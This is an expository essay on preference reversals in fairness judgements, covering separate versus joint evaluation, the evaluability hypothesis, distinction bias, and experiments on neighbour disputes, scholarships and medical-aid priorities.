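# Whether reversals in judgements of fair distribution survive comparison, reflection and explanation

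## What a distributive reversal is, and how its survival is tested

When people considered one problem at a time, they offered more money to protect Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out than to help farm workers with skin cancer. When people saw the two problems side by side, they offered more for the farm workers.

Daniel Kahneman and Ilana Ritov published this finding in 1994, and Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed it alongside similar experiments in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. It is an example of a distributive reversal, in which a person or group ranks allocation A above allocation B under one question or procedure and B above A under another, even though each allocation still gives the same things to the same people (here, also animals). The allocations can be of money, medical treatment or any other kind of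 help.

A reversal may be a mistake that people would correct if they noticed it, or it may express something they would still care about after thinking it over. One way to find out is to help people understand their answers better, then check whether the reversal remains. Researchers can show them the options together, point out that their answers conflict, explain the trade-off, or let them think and talk it over.

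Separate evaluation means judging each option alone. Joint evaluation means judging the options side by side, with ties allowed. In a forced choice, the person also sees two options together but has to pick one and cannot declare a tie. Hsee and colleagues count all choice as joint evaluation, which is reasonable for most of their purposes, but the possibility of a tie matters more for fairness. Suppose ten people all think two ways of sharing out a vaccine are equally fair, and nine of them, when they have to pick, take whichever option comes first on the page. A reader would infer from the nine-to-one tally a preference that none of the ten people holds.

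Separate and joint evaluation are two ends of a range. Someone who judges one option on Monday and the other on Tuesday may remember Monday's and compare the two unprompted. Evaluation is purely separate only when different people see different options.

Researchers can also vary the kind of answer they ask for, such as a price, a rating or a choice, and this alone can produce a reversal. In the farm-worker experiment, people named a sum of money both times, so the side-by-side view made the difference. The original demonstration of a reversal between the two modes used a dispute between neighbours over money. People chose the more acceptable settlement in one condition and rated settlements one at a time in the other, so both the kind of answer and the way they saw the settlements changed.

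These reversals matter to anyone who collects judgements and acts on them. A health service may survey the public about which patients should come first. Companies that build AI systems ask people to compare pairs of answers, often by forced choice or something close to it, and train their models on the results. If a different form of question would have produced the opposite ranking, whoever designed the question has determined the ranking, perhaps without noticing. It would help to know which ranking, if either, people would stand by.

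### Three cases that are easy to confuse

In the strict sense, a contradiction requires one person to hold both of the conflicting views. Suppose Maria tells an interviewer that programme A is fairer than programme B, all things considered, and ten minutes later says that B is fairer than A, all things considered. Neither the programmes nor what she knows about them has changed. Unless she has changed her mind and would now reject her first answer, she holds two views that cannot both be right.

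Many published reversals are of a different kind, in which one group rates A, another rates B, and the researchers compare the averages. The averages can favour B even if everyone in both groups would rank A above B. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* using the size of numbers, about which nobody disagrees. They asked some online workers how large the number 2 is and others how large −2 is. Each person moved a slider between "very very small" and "very very large", which the researchers scored from 1 to 10. On average, −2 got 2.37 and 2 got 1.58. In a companion experiment, 9 averaged 2.43 and 009 averaged 1.94.

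Presumably nobody in these experiments believed that −2 is larger than 2. People probably judged each number against the others it brought to mind. To rate −2, a person has to think of negative numbers, and −2 does not look small beside −50. A person who rates 2 may think only of positive numbers, where 2 is near the bottom. The zeros in 009 suggest three-digit numbers, which make 9 look tiny.

Leong and colleagues also corrected a better-known example. Michael Birnbaum had reported in 1999 that people rate 9 as larger than 221, and psychologists often cite this as a reason to distrust comparisons between groups. Leong and colleagues replicated the result on Birnbaum's 1-to-10 scale, but it reversed when they used a scale from 1 to 1,000 or a slider without numbers. Just over half of the people who rated the number 9 on the original scale had answered "9". The result therefore depended on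 the scale, though Birnbaum's warning about such comparisons was sound.

Hsee and colleagues explain the farm-worker result in much the same way. People who consider only the mammals compare their near-extinction with other threats to wildlife, among which it ranks high, while people who consider only the farm workers compare skin cancer with other human illnesses, among which it may not stand out. Both reactions are compatible with the view that the farm workers matter more. A person who sees only one appeal still has to decide what counts as a generous sum for that sort of cause, even though money looks like a firmer scale than a slider.

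The remaining case is that of two descriptions that carry different information. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, asked 288 people in New York City parks to imagine that they were choosing the prizes in a game of pure chance for 100 school students. One question offered a choice between these packages:

- 33 students receive a $2,500 scholarship and 67 receive nothing.
- 34 students receive a $2,400 scholarship and 66 receive nothing.

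Of the 96 people who answered, 78% chose the slightly more equal package, with 34 winners. Another 96 people read about the same prizes awarded in two rounds. In the first round, 66 students drop out with nothing. In the second, either 33 of the remaining 34 students receive $2,500 and one receives nothing, or all 34 receive $2,400. In this group, 91% chose the more equal package, although the final distribution of money is the same as before.

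This is a shift rather than a reversal, since most people in both groups preferred the same package. Michaelson also could not catch anyone in a contradiction, because he kept each test question and its control in separate surveys so that people would not notice the similarity and make their answers consistent. Still, if the two groups were alike, and leaving chance variation aside, at least one person in eight would have chosen differently if given the other version. We cannot tell from the figures who those people are or whether any of them would defend both answers. For −2 and 2, we cannot infer even this much, because nobody in either group ranked anything.

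A person who chose differently in the two versions may not have made a mistake. Michaelson treats the shift as a bias, one that psychologists already knew from choices about gambles, and he may be right. But his instructions placed the game in a public assembly, and in the two-round version one student reaches the final and then watches the other 33 win. Someone who minds about that has a reason, unrelated to confusion, to prefer the equal package more strongly in that version, even though the money is the same.

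*Rational Choice in Context* (Sher, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) states that, as a general rule, different answers in different contexts show an error only if the information is constant and the correct ranking of the options is complete, so that there is always a best answer. Researchers can do much to address the first condition by checking what people took each description to mean. Completeness is harder to establish. The question of which number is larger has a best answer, but it is much less clear that every pair of allocations has a correct order of fairness.

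The requirement that the same people receive the same things also excludes some results that look like reversals. When the prizes were small, 64% of the people Michaelson asked preferred giving seven students a $10 gift card each to giving all 100 students 70 cents off a purchase. When the prizes were a hundred times larger, 61% preferred giving everyone $70 to giving seven students $1,000 each. But $70 buys a textbook and 70 cents buys almost nothing, so someone who favours equal shares only when the shares are worth having could give both answers without reversing their judgement.

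### The test and its five results

The test begins with two conflicting judgements, preferably from the same person. The researcher checks that the recipients, the amounts and the information are the same in both. Then comes an idealization procedure, which is any step that aims to bring a judgement closer to what the person would hold with better information, more thought or greater consistency. Afterwards the researcher puts both original questions again, and makes sure the person knows that the earlier answers differed. There are five possible results:

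1. The person settles on A.
2. The person settles on B.
3. The person keeps both judgements and gives a reason that distinguishes the cases.
4. The person keeps both judgements without such a reason.
5. The person withdraws both judgements.

Suppose a donor, Ruth, receives two appeals a month apart and offers $40 for the mammals and $25 for the farm workers. When she later sees the appeals together, she puts the farm workers first. The charity points out the reversal. She may decide that sick people come first and cut her offer for the mammals. She may instead favour the mammals, because extinction is permanent and the workers can seek help elsewhere. She may explain that the $40 came from money she sets aside for wildlife, and that she never meant to rank mammals above people. She may stand by both answers without trying to reconcile them. Or she may admit that she doesn't know how to compare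 a sick person with a dying species, and withdraw all her answers.

A reversal survives if the person still gives both judgements after the procedure, knowing that they differ. Ruth's reversal therefore survives whether she explains it or shrugs. A considered value has to meet a stricter standard: the person must keep the judgement, and be able to give a reason for it, after understanding what it implies. Ruth's judgements would meet this standard if she gave the explanation about a wildlife budget and it was true. A shrug is harder to interpret, because she may hold a value she cannot put into words, be stubborn, or not have followed what the charity told her.

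People can also make up a reason on the spot, so we should check what else would follow if the reason were real. If Ruth really keeps a wildlife budget, she should offer less for the mammals in a month when she has already given to another wildlife fund. If she still offers $40, she probably came up with the budget afterwards. But a person who divides lottery tickets one way before a draw and another way halfway through it may have planned the switch from the beginning, in which case there is nothing to correct.

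When a reversal disappears, that does not mean both judgements were errors. If Ruth settles on the farm workers, she has kept one of her two judgements, and it may well be a considered value. For a group, the researcher needs to report how many people ended in each of the five ways, because a group with no reversals left can still be split evenly between A and B. Surveys should also record withdrawal separately from "no answer", since it may be the honest response of someone who sees that the options have no clear order.

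In tests that use joint evaluation, the side-by-side comparison often produces one of the two conflicting judgements and also serves as the procedure for resolving the conflict. A researcher who treats the side-by-side answer as the corrected one is assuming, without testing, that the separate judgement doesn't survive. To test whether it does, the researcher has to ask the separate question again after the comparison.

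That second look is worthwhile because joint evaluation may mislead. Hsee and colleagues think it is better in most cases because it makes the trade-offs clear, but they add that people may then give too much weight to a difference they would never notice if they lived with only one of the options. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, calls it "far too simple" to infer that more information makes a judgement more reliable, and asks whether either joint or separate evaluation deserves trust.

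### What survival is worth as evidence

Survival is evidence about whether a reversal expresses a value, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often errors survive too. Call a reversal a value (V) if the person would endorse both judgements with full understanding, and an error (E) if at least one of them is a slip. Write S for survival. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

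P(V | S) = P(S | V) × P(V) / [P(S | V) × P(V) + P(S | E) × P(E)]

Here P(V | S) is the probability that the reversal is a value, given that it survived. P(S | V) is the rate at which values survive the procedure, and P(S | E) is the rate at which errors do.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose that 100 reversals are tested, of which 50 reflect values and 50 reflect errors, and that 80% of the values and 40% of the errors survive. Then 40 values and 20 errors survive, so survival raises the probability that a reversal reflects a value from 50% to 67%. Of the 40 reversals that disappear, 10 reflected values that people gave up anyway, so disappearance lowers the probability to 25%. Both outcomes are useful evidence, but neither is close to proof.

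The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two survival rates, which here is two to one. If errors also survived 80% of the time, the probability would stay at 50% whether or not a reversal survived. So a finding that, say, 70% of reversals survived some procedure can't be interpreted on its own. It could be strong evidence of considered values, or it could come from a procedure that hardly anyone paid attention to.

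Survival can also be evidence that a reversal is an error. Suppose someone in authority gives the explanation, and sincere people defer to it while stubborn people do not. If values then survived 30% of the time and errors 40%, a reversal's survival would lower the probability that it reflects a value from 50% to 43%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who starts with only a 20% chance that a reversal reflects a value would move to 33% after the same two-to-one evidence, and would still think an error more likely. Passing a second procedure with the same survival rates would take someone who began at 50% to 80%, but only if the two procedures were independent, which they probably are not. A person who sticks to a judgement when somebody points out a conflict is likely to stick to it in a group discussion too.

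The invented numbers are hard to replace with measured ones. To learn how often errors survive, researchers need reversals that everybody agrees are errors, and a few come from shopping. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment with two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Students who saw only the smaller set offered more than students who saw only the larger one, but students who saw both offered more for the larger. It is hard to think of a good reason to pay more for fewer intact pieces.

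No case in distribution is that clear. The nearest is levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off. In terms of money alone, it resembles throwing away good plates. But some people think equality is worth some loss, and whether they are mistaken is disputed. So nobody can say exactly how often errors about fairness survive. Readers of these experiments have to estimate it roughly from the details, especially how well people understood the task and how much pressure they felt to change their answers.

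### Why understanding should separate values from errors

The main psychological argument for the test is the understanding/acceptance principle, which Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, took from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. It holds that the more deeply people understand a rule about how they ought to reason or decide, the more their answers tend to follow it. If that is true, errors that come from haste or confusion should become rarer as understanding grows, while judgements that rest on a value should mostly survive.

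If people understand a rule well and still decline to follow it, the rule may be wrong or may not apply to the case. Slovic and Tversky had this possibility in mind when they studied the sure-thing principle, which holds that an outcome that will happen whatever you choose should not affect your choice.

The scholarship questions contain a distributive version of the same idea. In the one-round version, 66 students could receive nothing under both packages. Michaelson also asked a question in which those 66 students receive $2,400 under both. The choice for the other 34 is unchanged, yet the share of people who chose the more equal package rose from 78% to 86%. This goes against the sure-thing principle, but it is not a distributive reversal, since students receive different amounts in the two questions. A defender of the principle would call the extra 66 scholarships irrelevant. A critic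 could reply that in the new question one student out of 100 receives nothing, which is worse for that student than being one of 67.

Slovic and Tversky put arguments of this kind to people who had chosen between gambles. Each person read a case against their choices and then chose again. Their choices did not generally move towards the sure-thing principle. The sample was only 29 people and the gambles were hypothetical, so the result is suggestive at most, but it counts against the idea that everyone who breaks the principle has failed to understand it.

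Stanovich and West tested the understanding/acceptance principle both by experiment and by correlation. In the experimental method, researchers explain a rule to people and see whether their answers change. In the correlational method, researchers explain nothing and see whether more reflective people follow the rule more often. Both methods can be used for questions of distribution, but they have different weaknesses. Explaining a rule can put pressure on people to agree with it. The correlational method avoids that, but reflective people may also differ from others in education, income and politics, all of which could affect what they think is fair.

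Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, a commentary on Stanovich and West's research, sees little evidence that anyone can successfully apply the principle to decide between rival norms. His subtitle is "I understand it, but don't accept it", and a person can sincerely take that position on most questions of fairness. Part of the difficulty is measuring understanding. An experimenter who treats every refusal as proof of misunderstanding makes the principle impossible to refute and can learn nothing from it. Experimenters therefore need to check understanding separately, before asking for a verdict, by finding out whether the person can state who gains under each option, who loses, and by how much.

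Experimenters must also choose what to explain. A logic puzzle has a textbook rule they can use, but for a division of money or medical care they must decide whether to present the case for the larger total, the case for equal shares, or both. Some philosophers object that any such decision already favours one theory of fairness. An experiment that presents both cases and finds people moving mostly in one direction is better evidence than an experiment that presents only one.

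## How comparing options side by side changes a judgement

Comparison is the least intrusive of the idealization procedures. The researcher only puts a second option next to the first, without explaining anything or pointing out a conflict. Psychologists first saw its effect in the dispute between neighbours mentioned earlier.

### A dispute between neighbours

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to imagine a dispute between two neighbours. A vacant lot lay between the houses, and the neighbours had to split either the revenue from selling it or a tax bill that came with it. Each participant took the side of one homeowner and judged possible settlements. The researchers varied how much the participant would get and whether the neighbour would get the same or more. Two of the settlements were:

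- $600 for you and $800 for your neighbour.
- $500 for each of you.

When people saw this pair together, 75% judged the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when people rated the acceptability of settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

The equal split is a form of levelling down, because the neighbour gets $300 less and the participant $100 less than under the unequal settlement. People who rated the settlements one at a time may never have noticed that both lose money under the equal split.

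Averages alone could explain the reversal with −2 and 2, but not this one, because the 71% are individuals who rated both settlements and put the equal one higher. If the people in the two conditions were alike, and leaving chance variation aside, at least 46% of them (75 plus 71, minus 100) would choose the unequal settlement but rate the equal one higher.

The cause of the shift is harder to identify because the presentation of the options and the kind of answer changed together. AI developers who collect both ratings and pairwise choices face the same problem. When forced to choose, people give extra weight to the attribute they see as more important. This effect, called prominence, may have added to the shift.

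In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students in Chicago to imagine that they needed a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Every student answered by naming a salary, whether they saw one candidate or both. Students who saw both offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced candidate and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced candidate or $32,700 to the one with better grades.

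As in the farm-worker experiment, the reversal came solely from changing whether people saw the candidates separately or side by side. Offers to the experienced candidate changed the most, because he or she looked much weaker alone than beside a rival with 10 programs. The $2,000 lead in the side-by-side condition could have been chance, but the change between the conditions was too large to be chance.

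The neighbour dispute is also harder to interpret because the judge stood to gain. Bazerman and colleagues found that people care a great deal about relative payoffs when they judge a single outcome, and more about their own payoff when they choose between outcomes. An extra $100 for yourself is a good reason to accept a settlement, but it doesn't make the settlement fair. Some of the 75% may have seen more clearly that both neighbours would gain, and others only that they themselves would.

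Self-interest could have affected the single ratings too. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) found in an earlier study of disputes, *Social utility and decision making*, that satisfaction fell steeply as people got less than the other party but only slightly as they got more. A participant who marks down the $600 settlement may therefore dislike getting less than the neighbour without objecting to inequality as such. Because the neighbour always got the same or more, the results can't separate these two attitudes. Adding a settlement of $800 for you and $600 for your neighbour would help separate them, since someone who objects to inequality in general should mark that down as well.

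People in a dispute may be unable to tell which attitude is their own. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, propose that when it is unclear what each side deserves, people tend to favour the interpretation that benefits them. A third person with no stake in the outcome would be a better judge, and if that person's ranking also reversed, self-interest could not explain the reversal.

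### Evaluability

The leading explanation of these reversals is the evaluability hypothesis. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Suppose two options differ on two attributes, one hard to evaluate and one easy. People who see only one option can't tell whether its value on the hard attribute is high or middling, so they judge it mostly on the easy attribute. People who see both options can tell which is higher on the hard attribute, so they give that attribute more weight. The easy attribute gains much less weight, because people could already judge it. If the hard attribute is important enough, or the options differ enough on it, the ranking reverses.

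In the neighbour dispute, Hsee and colleagues take the participant's own payoff to be hard to evaluate and equality to be easy. Few people know whether $600 is a good settlement for a share in a vacant lot, but everyone can see whether two amounts are the same. Someone who sees only the unequal settlement probably judges the $600 mainly against the neighbour's $800, and it looks poor. Someone who also sees the equal split can compare the $600 with the $500 they would get under that option, and it looks better.

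A value can be hard to evaluate even when people understand it perfectly. A traveller knows what $50 is worth but may have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room in a country she has never visited. Evaluability therefore depends on what the judge knows, and Hsee and colleagues distinguish three states of knowledge:

- With no reference information, people know only that more is better. They rate every value as roughly neutral, so a graph of ratings against values is nearly flat.
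- With a known neutral point, such as an average, people rate values above it as good and values below it as bad, but hardly separate two values on the same side.
- With a known range, people can place any value between the worst and the best. Ratings rise steadily, and more steeply if the range is narrow.

They tested this with 294 students, who played university admissions staff and rated a foreign applicant called Jane. Jane had taken an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw just one score for her: 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Some students learned nothing about the distribution of scores. Others learned that the average was 1,250, and the rest learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. The table gives Jane's average rating, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

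| What students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The range | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students given no reference information, average judgements of Jane at the lowest and highest scores differed by 0.71 of a point, which could easily be chance. Among students who knew the average score, the gap was 2.28 points, most of it between 1,200 and 1,300, on either side of the average. Among students who knew the range, the gap was 5.26 points, and judgements differed reliably between every pair of scores. All of these students judged Jane alone, so reference information was enough to change how much her score affected their judgements.

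If missing knowledge causes a reversal, supplying it should remove the reversal even when people see only one option. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. The students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Those who saw one player offered more for the 20-disc model, by $256 to $212, while those who saw both offered more for the 5-disc model, by $228 to $204. Hsee then told other students that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for the 5-disc model in both conditions, by $222 to $177 when they saw one player and by $222 to $186 when they saw both.

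For CD players, then, the separate judgement came from not knowing a fact about the market, and people who knew it agreed with the people who compared. It is less certain that the neighbour dispute works the same way. Hsee and colleagues mention a related study in which MBA students judged job offers that differed in what the student would be paid and in how fairly the company treated people. The students' rankings also reversed, although they must have had a fair idea of what salaries were on offer. Hsee and colleagues suggest that comparison made salaries even easier to evaluate. That may be true, but if comparison can always make something a little easier to evaluate, it is hard to find a case that would count against the evaluability hypothesis.

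Bazerman and two colleagues offered a rival explanation in 1998. They suggested that in disputes over money and fairness, equality is something people *want* to consider, while their own payoff is something they think they *should* consider, and that judging one option alone leaves more room for wants. Many people would expect the opposite, that they want the money but should consider fairness. Hsee and colleagues object that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute is the "want" and which the "should", and that the theory doesn't explain why information about a range can remove a reversal. They still leave open which explanation fits these disputes, or whether both do. The answer affects which judgement we should trust. The choice between options is closer to people's considered values if their dislike of unequal shares is an impulse they would rather overrule, but the rating of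 a single option is closer if that dislike is a conviction that seeing an extra $100 overrides.

### A toy model

A small invented model shows how a ranking can reverse while a person's values stay the same. Let *e* be the evaluability of the participant's own payoff, from 0 (no idea whether the amount is good) to 1 (a full grasp of what it is worth). Say that the extra $100 in the unequal settlement is worth 1 unit to the participant when she grasps it fully, and that equality is worth 0.5 units. Equality is easy to see, so it counts in full whether she sees one settlement or two. The advantage of the unequal settlement is then

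*e* − 0.5

Equality is worth 0.5 in both cases. If *e* is 0.2 when she sees one settlement at a time, the unequal split's advantage is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she rates the equal split higher. If comparison raises *e* to 0.9, the advantage becomes 0.4 and she rates the unequal split higher.

With these values of *e*, only people who value equality at between 0.2 and 0.9 units reverse their judgement. Someone who values it at 0.1 favours the unequal settlement both times, and someone who values it at 0.95 favours the equal split both times. Finding no reversal in a particular person in a survey is therefore weak evidence that comparison didn't affect her, since her judgement could have moved a long way without crossing zero.

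Comparison looks like an improvement in the model because the model assumes that *e* measures how well a person grasps the payoff. But comparison might instead exaggerate the difference between payoffs. Suppose that seeing $600 right beside $500 makes the extra $100 count for 1.4 units when it is worth only 1. A person for whom equality is worth 1.2 units would then choose the unequal settlement, although she would reject it if she grasped the value of the money accurately. The dispute over which mode is better centres on whether comparison leads people to give the money the right weight or too much.

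### Whether comparison gives the better judgement

The case for comparison is strongest where one option is plainly better. Besides the dinnerware, Hsee (1998) used two servings of ice cream. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another piled 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. People who saw only one serving offered more for the 7 ounces, because an overflowing cup looks generous, but people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces.

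Comparison can also make people respond to numbers that they would otherwise ignore. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey that asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from dying in oil ponds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. In a different study, quantity had much more effect on people's valuations when they valued several quantities of the same good. This is a reason to favour comparison when options differ in how many recipients they can reach. Experiments on whom to help also involve justifiability, which is how far people think an attribute ought to influence the decision. Li and Hsee (2019) distinguish this from evaluability.

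Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Frisch and Jones (1993) asked people to recall one decision that had turned out very well and one that had turned out very badly. The largest difference in how people had made the two decisions was whether they had considered alternatives. The finding is suggestive, though people who know a decision went wrong may remember it as more careless than it was.

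Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) independently repeated Hsee's experiments, including those on ice cream and dinnerware, in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, and called the outcome "mostly successful". *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a talk at a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, gave figures for the 403 participants. In separate evaluation, people again valued the smaller option more in all three experiments. The effects, measured as the gap between the averages divided by the spread of the answers, were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original experiments.

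The evidence was weaker for the claim that everybody had taken for granted, that people who see both options will value the larger one more. Judging the options separately does seem to mislead people in these cases, but the evidence that comparison corrects the error is less solid than it looked. Advocates of comparison rely on that correction, especially in cases with an obvious right answer. Comparison can hardly be more dependable in a dispute about fairness, where people disagree about the right answer.

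One objection to comparing options side by side is that it can draw attention to small differences that people won't notice after they choose. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and the other ugly but with slightly better sound. In the shop, a customer can hear the difference and may buy the ugly pair. At home she has nothing to compare them with, so she no longer notices the better sound, but she sees the ugly cabinets every day. In 2004 Hsee and Zhang called this overweighting of small differences "distinction bias".

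The neighbours will also live with just one settlement. A participant who takes the $600 may soon stop thinking about the $100 she gained over the equal split, but she will still live next door to the neighbour who got $800. Rating each settlement on its own could therefore be a better guide to which one will leave her more content than comparing them side by side.

Distinction bias is only a limited objection to comparing allocations in general, though. Hsee and colleagues apply their analysis mainly to decisions meant to produce a good experience, which is usually not the purpose of a fairness judgement. Better sound may be worth nothing if nobody notices it, but an extra $100 still helps someone pay a bill after they have forgotten the alternative. Similarly, if one health programme gives its patients two more years of life than another would have, they get those years whether or not they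 hear of the other programme. The objection is more serious when the differences are too small to change anyone's life, because comparison can make even those differences look decisive.

*Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) gives a philosophical version of the worry. In Jian's example, Chad values his settled marriage when he thinks about it alone, but a new relationship seems exciting next to it. He leaves the marriage, and without the contrast the new relationship loses its appeal. Jian argues that comparison distorts Chad's view of the new relationship and leads him to a choice he will stop valuing as soon as he makes it. Jian doesn't claim that judging options one at a time is free of error. He also confines the argument to people who haven't noticed that their two ways of judging disagree, since Chad could take the coming disappointment into account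 if he knew about it. Telling people about their reversal, which comparison alone does not do, would therefore meet part of his objection.

Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* that a person who judges one option alone may overlook something important because she can't evaluate it, while a person who compares options may give "undue attention" to a difference that matters little. In one of his election examples, people who compared two candidates preferred one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction to one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When people rated the candidates separately, the one with the clean record did better. Comparison drew attention to the difference in jobs, but voters can't determine from facts about the labour market how much a conviction should count.

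Sunstein also points out that sellers can exploit both separate and joint evaluation. A seller who expects customers to see only one product will display good features that they can evaluate without a comparison. A seller who expects customers to compare products will make it easy to compare them on a feature that sounds important. Allocations can be presented strategically too. Someone who wants people to accept $600 for themselves and $800 for a neighbour can present it next to $500 each, or next to $700 each, which is equal and also gives them more, if the aim is to have them reject it. Both presentations are joint evaluation, so what people prefer when they compare depends on who picked the alternatives.

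Showing people the whole range of options, which Sunstein calls global evaluation, would be a partial remedy. In *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023) he accepts that this is often not feasible, and holds that the right mode of evaluation depends on the goal. His point about goals fits the neighbour dispute fairly well. A mediator should put the two settlements side by side if the goal is for both parties to get as much money as possible, but has some reason to ask about each settlement alone if the goal is to keep them on speaking terms.

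In 2014 Sher and McKenzie argued that people who judge options side by side have different information from people who judge one alone, because the options themselves carry information. Suppose an employer who has never heard of a programming language considers a candidate who has written 70 programs in it. The employer has to guess what number is normal. An employer who also sees a candidate with 10 programs has more reason to think that 70 may be a lot. The two employers can therefore reasonably hold different beliefs about the same candidate and offer different salaries.

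To test this, Sher and McKenzie used a version of Hsee's hiring problem and split the work between two groups. People in the first group saw the experienced candidate, the candidate with better grades, or both, and then estimated what counted as low, average and high experience among applicants. Their estimates depended heavily on whom they had seen. The researchers gave each person's estimates as background information to someone in the second group, who saw only one candidate and named a salary. The second group's offers showed the same reversal, although nobody in it had compared two candidates.

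The experiment shows that inferences about what is normal are enough to produce the reversal. It doesn't show that they always cause it, because people who aren't asked for an estimate may not make one. The mechanism is close to the evaluability hypothesis, in which a second option also helps people judge the first. But Sher and McKenzie's view is more charitable to people who reverse, because it treats their separate judgement as a sensible answer to a question that left something out.

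The joint judgement may still be wrong, because two options are a tiny sample and an experimenter usually picks them to make a point. If most applicants had written 500 programs, the candidate with 70 would be nearly as inexperienced as the one with 10, and people who compared only those two would overestimate how much the difference mattered. Comparison improves a judgement only to the extent that the options shown are representative. The argument for comparison is also weaker for equality than for programming experience, because people can see that $600 and $800 are unequal without looking at other settlements.

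Researchers could test these explanations against each other by repeating the neighbour dispute with the kind of information that Hsee gave to buyers of CD players. They would tell people that settlements for a lot like this one usually give each owner between $450 and $650, then ask them to rate the two settlements one at a time. If people now rated the unequal settlement higher, the original ratings probably reflected ignorance about the money. If they still rated the equal split higher, and third parties with nothing to gain did too, the preference for it would be much harder to dismiss as an error.

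## Which preferences about whom to help survive comparison

A donor may favour a patient whose name she knows, or a relative, or someone who is ill today over someone who will fall ill next year. Such a preference is a partiality if it gives some people priority for a reason other than how many she can help or how much good the help would do. Comparison weakens some partialities and strengthens others, even though it shows the donor that the same money could help more people elsewhere.

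### Seven features and three ways of answering

*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten online experiments in which 9,187 people, most of them American, judged imaginary medical projects after passing checks on their reading. The experiments tested seven features that earlier research had linked to more generous help: whether participants learn who the patients are, whether the project treats a large share of those who need it, whether the patients are relatives or compatriots, whether they are ill now or will be in a year, and whether they are children, women, or people with healthy habits.

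In separate evaluation, each person read about one project and rated from 0 to 100 how good it seemed, how worthy of financing it was, and how much they approved of it. In joint evaluation, people rated two projects on the same scales. In forced choice, they picked one of the two. Erlandsson suggested that anyone who found the projects equally attractive use a random number generator, but he didn't record how many people did.

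He also varied the number of patients. In half of the comparisons, both projects treated the same number, which shows whether a feature matters when nothing else is at stake. In the other half, the project with the feature treated two fewer patients, which shows whether people think the feature is worth that loss. The table gives four results from the second half, with average ratings in the middle columns and numbers of people in the last.

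| Projects | Rated separately | Rated side by side | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identified patient or three unidentified | 56 and 60 | 49 and 77 | 17 and 113 |
| Four out of 4 in need or six out of 100 | 73 and 44 | 80 and 63 | 33 and 38 |
| Four patients now or six in a year | 69 and 70 | 80 and 71 | 55 and 14 |
| One relative or three strangers | 70 and 63 | 71 and 76 | 52 and 22 |

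Only the last row contains a clear distributive reversal. People who judged one project at a time favoured the relative, people who rated both favoured the strangers, and people who had to choose favoured the relative again. In the first and third rows, the separate ratings are too close to show a preference, so comparison produced one. In the second, a large lead shrank to an almost even split.

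Different people answered in each column, and nobody went back to judging a project on its own after comparing it with another. In these experiments, then, saying that a preference survives comparison only means that it still appears when people see both options. This is a weaker standard than the survival of a reversal, which requires people to know that their answers differ.

### What gains weight when people compare

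When two options differ in two ways, a reversal alone doesn't show which difference began to count for more or less. Li and Hsee (2019) make this criticism of most earlier research on joint and separate evaluation in *Beyond preference reversal*. Erlandsson's equal-number comparisons help answer it.

With three patients on each side, the relatives' project led the strangers' project by 9 points when people rated the two separately and by 8 when they rated them side by side. With one relative against three strangers, its lead was 2 points smaller in the separate ratings, at 7, but 13 points smaller in the side-by-side ratings, which put it 5 points behind. So people gave kinship about the same weight either way, and the ratings reversed because the number of patients mattered more when people compared the projects.

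The same subtraction works for the other three cases:

| Feature | Lead with equal numbers, separately | Lead with equal numbers, side by side | Lead lost with two fewer patients, separately | Lead lost with two fewer patients, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 10 | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| Everyone in need treated | 35 | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| Ill now | 3 | 24 | 4 | 14 |
| Relative | 9 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

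The side-by-side figures come from groups of 64 to 129 people, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but the large changes are informative. In three of the four cases, the number of patients mattered much more in side-by-side comparison, as we would expect of an attribute that people find hard to evaluate on its own. But the importance of being ill now increased even more.

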